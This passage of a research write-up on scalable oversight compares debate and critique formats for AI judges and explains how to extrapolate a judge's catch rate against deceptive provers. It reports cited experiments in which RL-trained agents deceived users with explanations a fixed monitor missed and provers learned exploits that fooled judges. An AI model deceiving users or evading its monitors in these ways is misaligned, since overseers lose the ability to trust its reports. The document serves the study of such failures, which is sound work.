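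The Lean result is harder to explain. The prover had to write a proof that the Lean proof checker would accept, and the judge had to predict whether it would pass. Adding a rebuttal increased the judge's confidence in the submitted proofs while making them correct less often. A developer who chose the format with the most rounds because it worked on programming would have made the wrong choice here. (Nobody needs a language-model judge for Lean proofs, since the checker can settle the matter. That is what makes the task useful as a test.)

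Critiques and rebuttals also add a lot of text, so the gains could have come from the extra computation alone. To check, Arcadia Alignment gave a solution-only prover enough extra thinking to match the longest exchange. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

### Does the critic need optimizing?

Optimizing the critic by choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no difference on any of the three tasks, compared with just prompting it. The uncertainty is large because the main experiments used only 28 questions, 10 of them on programming. Arcadia Alignment resampled questions, solutions and critiques to calculate intervals, and couldn't tell whether the small gains from optimizing the critic on programming were real. The sample was small partly because of cost, since the exchanges for a single question required about 52,500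 model calls and cost about $500.

Results also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. On five programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it could work out a specific input that made the program fail. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and optimization made the result worse.

In one published example, a strong critic persuaded the judge to reject a faulty program, but its argument contained an error. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a small network, and it used a wrong formula. A weak critic tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to match each time, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The strong critic found a case where the formula gives 6, said that the correct value was 4, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The correct value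 is 5, because the random walker starts between two end points, reaches one on the first move, returns on the second, and needs three more moves on average to reach the other. A judge that trusts this kind of argument could also reject a correct program.

Optimizing the critic might also seem pointless because, even with the "unoptimized" critic, a solution's value is the judge's average score over the whole pool of critiques, which already removes much of the noise. A follow-up analysis found that averaging helped a lot, while choosing the strongest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A system that reads only one critique per answer would miss the benefit of averaging.

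Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. When they trained a prover against a critic that didn't learn, the results were similar to or worse than training with no critic. The difference could come from the kind of pressure, since only a trained prover can learn what a particular critic misses. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models also differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that a fixed critic that works under best-of-N will also work under RL.

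### What formats do without optimization

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared formats with no optimization against the judge. It tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger prover and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems or 120 grid puzzles. In consultancy, the prover wrote its own answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic also decided whether the answer was right and argued for its view. The critic could agree with the prover, so it was more like a second checker than an opponent.

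For three of the five pairs, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. Debate had no clear effect for the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those in debate, where it mostly summarized what others had said.

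Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues recommend a single critique as a less expensive format for labelling answers, but say their results don't cover training.

That caution seems right. Rebuttals had no effect without optimization in this experiment, but they helped under best-of-N on two of the three tasks that Arcadia Alignment tested, and they helped a weakened judge in the RL runs. This is the best available evidence that rebuttals help more as pressure grows, but it is weak because the experiments used different models and tasks, and Kenton and colleagues' normal judge gained nothing from rebuttals even during training.

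Even without optimization, the ranking of formats can depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates about unfamiliar technologies raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy didn't improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. A developer can't assume that the best format for a model judge is also the best for the people it stands in for.

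Tests without optimization pressure are especially hard to interpret for formats that rely on cooperation. In *disagreement resolution*, two models look for the point on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges were right 62.1% of the time with this format, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. But they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both formats are vulnerable to dishonest models. Their analysis also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both models agree on. A prover trained against this format could therefore succeed by persuading the other model, without fooling the judge directly.

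### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs an adversary that adapts to each format separately. Otherwise a new format may look strong only because no adversary has adapted to it. Arnesen and colleagues tested *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither consultant sees the other's case. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. But the researchers had trained the consultants only to win ordinary consultancies, so the result doesn't show how the judge would do against consultants trained for the double version.

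The formats should also match in effort and length. It helps to count each side's effort separately, because in a real system the attacker controls the solutions and rebuttals while the defender supplies the critiques. Choosing the best of 10 solutions takes 10 verdicts without a critic, but 100 if the critic can choose among 10 critiques of each solution. The attacker's effort in writing solutions stays the same, but the defender does much more work. A control such as Arcadia Alignment's extra thinking time can then show whether any gain comes from the format or just from the added computation.

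A third condition is that the judge should accept the same share of correct answers in every format. Critiques tend to make a judge stricter, which raises the catch rate even if the judge is no better at telling right from wrong. Suppose a judge votes eight times and accepts an answer that gets at least five votes:

| Format and cut-off | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
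| Solution alone, 5 of 8 votes | 85% | 40% |
| With a critique, 5 of 8 votes | 70% | 20% |
| With a critique, 3 of 8 votes | 85% | 36% |

The critique seems to halve the number of wrong answers accepted at the same cut-off, but it hardly helps at the same true-positive rate. Each format therefore needs its own cut-off, set before training, as Wang did for each judge. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections while the prover's accuracy still rose.

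Finally, researchers should test every format on the same questions. In the example at the start of this section, all of format B's failures come from a tenth of the questions, so a test set with few of those questions would make format B look nearly perfect. When some answers fail or run too long, researchers also have to drop the same questions from every format, as Elasky and colleagues did.

| Condition | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Arcadia Alignment | Elasky and colleagues |
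|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary adapts to each format | Yes, by training | Yes, by selection | No |
| Effort and length match | No | Partly, with a control for extra thinking | Partly, with a second consultant on programming problems |
| Equal true-positive rates | No | No | Not fixed, but nearly equal in the successful pairs |
| Same questions | Yes, in the main runs | Yes | Yes |
| Main outcome | Prover's accuracy and judge's correlation | Accuracy of the chosen solution | Judge's verdicts on right and wrong answers |

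None of the three experiments meets all four conditions, and the two that include optimization don't report a catch rate as their main result. The prover's accuracy is not a substitute for the catch rate. If training raises the prover's accuracy from 65% to 75% but the judge's catch rate on wrong answers falls from 60% to 30%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted rises from 14% to 17.5%.

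The correlation that Kenton and colleagues tracked is closer to what is needed, but like accuracy, it can stay the same while the catch rate changes. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and catches 50% of wrong ones has a correlation of about 0.53, and so does a judge that accepts 79% and catches 80%.

The provers in these experiments also had no lasting incentive to give wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues prompted theirs to give wrong answers, but the prover soon learned to ignore the prompt because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the judge's approval. To test output formats against deception directly, an experiment would have to keep rewarding the prover for wrong answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky provers.

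It would also have to test the format that people will use. Kenton and colleagues intend to discard the critic after training and give users only the prover's first answer. Those users would judge a solution without a critique, so they need the catch rate for that format, measured on answers from a prover that learned to withstand critics.

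## How far can a measured curve be extended?

Format B beat format A at high pressure in the previous section's example because its catch rate never fell below 90%, an assumption that would be hard to confirm by experiment. A test might draw 100 wrong answers per question, while a prover in use gets 10,000 tries. Estimating the catch rate at 10,000 tries then requires extending the curve far past the data, and the estimate depends mostly on the questions where none of the 100 answers fooled the judge.

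### Where the shape of the curve comes from

Let the *fooling rate* of a question, *q*, be the chance that the judge accepts a randomly drawn wrong answer to it. As before, the catch rate on that question after N independent tries is (1 − *q*)<sup>N</sup>. Over a set of questions, numbered by *i*,

catch rate at N = average of (1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>N</sup>

On any single question, the catch rate falls exponentially with the number of tries. The average across questions usually falls more slowly, because the judge fails first on the questions where it is easiest to fool. If the fooling rate (the chance that one try fools the judge) is 10%, the judge will almost certainly accept a deceptive answer within 100 tries, but if it is 0.1%, the judge will probably reject all 100. Roughly, the questions where the judge has still not been fooled after N tries are those with fooling rates below 1/N,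 so the far end of the curve depends on how many questions have very small fooling rates.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this formula to explain a puzzle about repeated attempts at the same problems. On each of 128 competition mathematics problems, the chance that all N of a model's attempts failed shrank exponentially with N, but the average over the problems shrank only as a power of N. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average falls as N<sup>−*b*</sup> for large N exactly when the density of success rates *q* is proportional to *q*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero. The same mathematics applies to judges, with a problem that a model never solves corresponding to a question on which nobody fools the judge.

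*More Bang for the Buck* has a short derivation of one direction. Suppose the density of fooling rates near zero is *c* × *q*<sup>α−1</sup>. For large N, (1 − *q*)<sup>N</sup> is close to e<sup>−N*q*</sup>, and substituting *z* = N*q* into the average gives

catch rate at N ≈ *c* N<sup>−α</sup> × ∫ *z*<sup>α−1</sup> e<sup>−*z*</sup> d*z* = *c* Γ(α) N<sup>−α</sup>

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

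The *Beta distribution* is the usual choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to *q*<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>β−1</sup>, so it has the right shape near zero and always gives a power law with exponent α. When α is 1, the average is exactly β/(β + N). The table compares this case with two others, all with an average fooling rate of 1%.

| Tries (N) | Every question at 1% | Beta, α = 1 and β = 99 | A tenth of questions at 10%, the rest at 0 |
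|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 1% | 90% |

A test with one answer per question would give the same result for all three. In the Beta column, the catch rate eventually falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in tries, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. The catch rate in the last column never falls below the share of questions with a fooling rate of exactly zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the catch rate falls faster than any power of N if questions with tiny fooling rates are rare enough.

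A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of *q* follows a bell curve, gives something in between. The questions that survive N tries are those with ln *q* below −ln N, in the bell curve's lower tail, which thins out faster and faster. The curve therefore keeps bending downwards on the logarithmic plot, and there is no fixed exponent. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a formula for how the exponent changes. With a median fooling rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 in ln *q*, the exponent is about 0.8 at 1,000 tries, 1.2 at 10,000 and 1.7 at 100,000. Extending the curve in a straight line from its slope at 1,000 tries would predict a catch rate of about 0.3% at 100,000 tries, but the true rate is about 0.04%.

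Researchers disagree about whether repeated attempts against models' safeguards follow a true power law or one with a drifting exponent.

### Two judges that look the same

A floor is the most valuable thing a curve could reveal, and also the easiest to infer mistakenly. Suppose two judges each have a fooling rate of 5% on a tenth of the questions. On the rest, one judge's fooling rate is zero and the other's is 1 in 10,000.

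| Tries (N) | Catch rate, other questions at 0 | Catch rate, other questions at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 33.1% |

A test with 200 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points at N = 100, so it can't detect a difference of 0.9 points. Both curves would appear to drop for a while and then level off near 90%. Extending both as flat lines would be correct for one judge but off by 57 points for the other.

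The counts for each question contain slightly more information than the curve. With 100 answers per question, an experimenter should find about 0.6 questions with exactly one accepted answer if the other questions have a fooling rate of zero, and about 2.4 if they have a rate of 1 in 10,000. But a test could easily find one or two such questions in either case. Drawing 1,000 answers per question would distinguish the two cases, because the judge would then accept about 18 answers to those other questions if their rate is 1 in 10,000 and none if it is zero.

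### Why more questions may not help

Adding questions would also eventually separate those two judges. In general, though, a larger test set can't make up for too few answers per question. Suppose one judge has a fooling rate of 0 on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, while a second has 5% on four fifths of them and 30% on the rest. An experimenter draws two wrong answers to each question. For both judges, 82% of questions will have no accepted answer, 16% will have one and 2% will have two, so adding questions can't separate them. Yet after 100 tries, the catch rate is 50% for the first judge, which has a floor, and 0.5% for the second.

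Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the counts from *n* answers per question determine the averages of *q*, *q*<sup>2</sup> and so on up to *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, and nothing else about how fooling rates vary. These averages are enough to calculate the catch rate for any N up to *n*. For larger N, different sets of fooling rates usually fit the same counts but give different catch rates, even with unlimited questions.

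They measured how much this matters with a public dataset of 10,000 attempts per problem. With only 16 attempts per problem, even with unlimited similar problems, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty for the two sets of competition mathematics results shrank to about 3%. The uncertainty can therefore shrink quickly as *n* grows, but nobody can count on that without knowing how the rates are distributed. These figures exclude ordinary sampling error.

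Singh and Singh also derive a simple bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the catch rate is *C* after *n* tries, then for any larger N

*C*<sup>N/*n*</sup> ≤ catch rate at N ≤ *C*

The lower limit applies if every question has the same fooling rate. The upper limit applies if the judge would never accept a wrong answer to any of the questions that survived the first *n* tries. To allow for sampling error, the experimenter puts the bottom of the confidence interval for *C* into the left side and the top into the right. Suppose that the judge accepts at least one of 100 answers on 20 of 200 questions:

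| Tries (N) | Range for the catch rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 85% to 94% |
| 200 | 72% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 20% to 94% |
| 10,000 | 0% to 94% |

Extending the curve to twice the measured number of tries gives a range that a developer could still use. By 10,000 tries, the data rule out almost nothing, and the precision of any narrower forecast depends on an assumption about the fooling rates.

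### How well forecasts have worked

Such assumptions can still be good ones, and the sampling studies tested them on data that the forecaster hadn't seen. The standard method was to calculate the success rate for each N up to *n*, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons why this works badly. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line also fits the wrong part of the curve when *n* is small. In an invented case, let the catch rate be

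0.99/N + 0.01/N<sup>0.1</sup>

The first term dominates up to 10 tries, and a straight line through N = 1 and N = 10 predicts a catch rate of 0.013% at 10,000 tries. The true value is 0.41%, about 30 times higher, because the slowly falling second term dominates by then. A straight line therefore underestimates the catch rate when a few questions are unusually resistant, and overestimates it when the fooling rates are log-normal.

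Both Schaeffer and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of success rates, then calculate the curve from it. When a problem has no successes in *n* samples, the forecaster can't tell whether its success rate is zero or just too small to show up. But the forecaster can count such problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose the distribution that gave about the right share of them. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error of their estimate was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line.

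Kazdan and colleagues assumed a Beta distribution and found the values of α and β that best explained the number of successes across all problems. They also changed the sampling so that each new attempt went to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. This puts most of the attempts into the hard problems, which determine the far end of the curve.

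They tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming, mathematics and safety benchmarks. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted success rates for up to 1,000 attempts and compared the predictions with the full records. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the older methods, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. Straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%.

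In a test on artificial data, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 64 problems with only four attempts each. Its typical error was about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for Schaeffer and colleagues' method. However, the success rates in this test were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the data matched the shape the method assumes.

The assumed shape may be wrong for real data. Singh and Singh checked Beta forecasts on four combinations of model and benchmark, and in one of them the forecast understated the share of unsolved problems at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all of the remaining failures came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved 0.13% of the time. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. The absolute error was small, since only about 0.2% of problems remained unsolved on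 average, but it would matter more for a judge that guards against rare failures.

A Beta distribution also has no floor, because it puts no questions at exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a set in which half of the problems have a 30% success rate and half are impossible. Until the impossible problems have had many attempts, the method can't distinguish them from hard ones and predicts too many successes. Applied to a judge with a real floor, it would predict a catch rate that is too low. That is the safer mistake, but it could lead a developer to reject a good judge. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with an extra group of problems at zero. This allows for a floor, but the size of that group is hard to measure, as the two judges in the earlier table show.

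### Forecasting the weakest question

An attacker who can choose the question cares about the questions with the highest fooling rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 queries was to make a model produce an unwanted output, then predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the same source. Applied to a judge, the same method would predict how easily a prover could fool the judge on the worst question in a much larger set.

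The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For many distributions, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. Plotting the logarithm of that share against the score then gives a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend to the larger number of queries.

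| Forecast of the highest probability | Extreme-value method | Log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by far more than 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, averaging less than two percentage points. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from about 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3.

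The log-normal forecasts show why fitting the whole distribution can be a mistake. Most of the queries that determine the fit are ordinary and may have little in common with the few dangerous ones. But an extreme-value forecast depends on only ten queries, so another sample from the same source could give a different result. Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, and did not test an attacker who adapts. Kazdan and colleagues similarly assume fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success, which excludes attempts that learn from earlier failures. A red team that studies the judge's rejections would violate both assumptions.

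### Why training curves are harder to extend

Best-of-N curves are easier to extrapolate than RL curves. All N answers come from the same prover, so the fooling rates don't change as N grows. Every RL step changes the prover, and a flat stretch in the curve may only mean that a better strategy is still too rare to see.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained AI agents with a monitor that reduced the reward when it detected deception. In a role-playing task, a user asked the agent about its secret goal or about a mistake that only the agent knew it had made. With a fixed monitor, the rate of deception first fell and then rose sharply. In a second task, where agents answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden tool that gave the answers, use of that tool followed the same pattern.

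Someone who stopped measuring during the decline would have concluded that the monitor was working. But by the end of training, all three models deceived the user in at least 80% of role-playing cases. The largest model did so in 80% of cases with the fixed monitor, compared with 31% after training on the task reward alone, although both figures varied a lot.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to deceptive explanations that the monitor missed. It caught simple lies, so the agent's explanations shifted towards ones the monitor accepted, such as inventing a respectable reason for a biased recommendation or admitting to an action but presenting it as an honest mistake. Once one such answer went unpenalized, training reinforced it until it dominated. The examples fit this account, but the researchers didn't trace a particular phrase from its first appearance to its dominance. A reversal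 isn't inevitable, since in a third task, online shopping, the fixed monitor almost eliminated the use of restricted tools for two of the three models.

When Li and colleagues kept training the monitor alongside the agent, deception in the role-playing task ended at between 6% and 9%. That is a much better result, but the curve is no easier to extend, because the monitor is now changing too. A catch rate measured at step 100 doesn't describe the monitor at step 200, which has been trained further.

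A calculation shows how a new strategy can take over while staying hidden. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of a prover's ordinary wrong answers, but none that use the new strategy. At first the prover uses the strategy once in 100,000 answers, and training doubles the ratio of answers using it to ordinary ones every 20 steps.

| Training step | Wrong answers using the new strategy | Catch rate |
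|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 200 | 1% | 89% |
| 300 | 25% | 68% |
| 400 | 91% | 8% |

With a few hundred test answers at each checkpoint, the curve would look flat up to step 200. Fitting a more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, because these points look the same as those from a run in which no such strategy exists. Accuracy may also fall further after a first drop, since in three of four comparable runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit emerged 10 to 130 steps after the first and replaced it.

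Reading the wrong answers that the judge accepts may give an earlier warning than the curve. At step 200 in the example, the new strategy accounts for only 1% of all wrong answers but about 9% of the accepted ones. A person who reads 100 accepted wrong answers would probably find about nine that use the same trick, compared with usually none at step 100. This only works if the trick is recognizable and the experimenter knows which answers are wrong.

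### What a modest extension can justify

Extending a curve is most reliable when only the number of tries changes, say from 100 to 200 or 300, and the attack, judge, output format and type of question stay the same. In that case, Singh and Singh's bound gives a range without assuming anything about the distribution of fooling rates, and a fitted Beta distribution gives a more precise forecast within that range. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct measurements, the range the data allow and forecasts from a fitted model separately, so that readers can see which numbers depend on the model.

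A forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same problem for forecasts of how a model's training loss falls with computing power. The effect of an error in the fitted exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data, and estimating a floor as well adds more uncertainty. For a judge whose catch rate follows a power law, an error of 0.2 in the exponent changes the forecast by about 15% when N doubles, but by a factor of 2.5 when N increases a hundredfold.

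A held-out check at higher pressure is the best protection against a bad fit. The experimenter could draw 100 answers to each of 200 questions and fit the curve, then draw 1,000 answers to each of 50 new questions and see whether the catch rate at 1,000 tries falls inside the predicted interval. The check requires 50,000 extra answers, more than the original 20,000, but it tests the forecast at ten times the original pressure. If the check fails, the experimenter should report the new measurement and drop the forecast. If it succeeds, it gives some support for extending the curve slightly past 1,000 tries, but not to 100,000.

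The check works less well for small differences. With 50 questions, a true catch rate of 81% would usually give a measurement between 70% and 92%, so the check would often fail to distinguish the two judges whose catch rates at that pressure are 90.0% and 81.4%. It is better to look at the counts as well, and to add answers for questions where the judge has accepted none, as Kazdan and colleagues do.

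### What zero failures can show

The earlier limit for attack runs that all fail also applies to single answers. If the judge rejects every one of *n* independently drawn wrong answers, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 rejections in a row, the false-positive rate could still be 1%, and after 30,000 it could still be 1 in 10,000. To rule out the judge without a floor in the earlier example, an experimenter would therefore need about 30,000 more answers to the questions where it had accepted nothing, and it would have to reject them all.

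A clean record is weak evidence of a judge's catch rate over a similar number of new tries. If the judge has rejected all *n* answers tried on a question, the 95% lower limit on its catch rate for N new tries at that question is 0.05<sup>N/*n*</sup>.

| Answers already rejected | Lower limit for 100 new tries |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

To be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 95%, the experimenter needs about 58 clean answers for each try the prover will get.

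What counts as a trial also matters. If the judge rejects 100 answers to each of 200 questions, the 20,000 rejections limit its average fooling rate on those questions to 0.015%. For similar questions outside the test, the sample size is only 200, and the judge could accept at least one answer in 100 tries on up to 1.5% of them. Testing more answers to the same 200 questions does not lower the 1.5% limit.

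### Where the data run out

No number of samples can establish a floor on accuracy, because a fooling rate of zero looks the same as one slightly too small to detect. Evidence for a floor has to come from how the judge works. The judge that solves each problem once, before seeing the prover's answer, and accepts only an exact match has a floor, which an experimenter can estimate by measuring how often its stored answer is right. We have no such reason to expect a floor for a language model that reads an argument and decides whether it is convincing. If such a judge's measured curve levels off at 90%, the most an experimenter can report is that accuracy was still 90% after the largest number of tries tested.

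A stronger prover needs a new curve, even if it writes the same kind of answer. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studied a simplified mathematical model in which some examples are inherently harder than others. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, but the exponent grew as the model trained on more data, up to a limit set by the examples, because training reduced the number of very hard cases. If judges behave similarly, a better prover would find fewer questions almost impossible to win, so the catch rate would start lower and fall faster with N. Levi checked the model's prediction in simulations and on two real datasets. None of these tests involved a judge, so the result is a reason to measure the curve again but can't supply the new exponent.

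A different attack can also change every fooling rate at once. On a question where random sampling fools the judge once in a million tries, a person might do it in ten minutes if they notice that the judge never checks units. The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover this, because its *n* trials all came from the old attack. For the same reason, a forecast from best-of-N can't predict how well RL will fool the judge, even if the forecast passes its held-out check.

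For a training run, the closest thing to a held-out check is to train for longer than planned. A developer who intends to stop at step 300 can continue one or two copies to step 600 with the same settings and measure the catch rate throughout. A flat catch rate in those copies doesn't guarantee the same result with another random seed. But a takeover at step 400 in one copy would show the developer, before they rely on the judge, that the flat catch rate up to step 300 was no reason for confidence.
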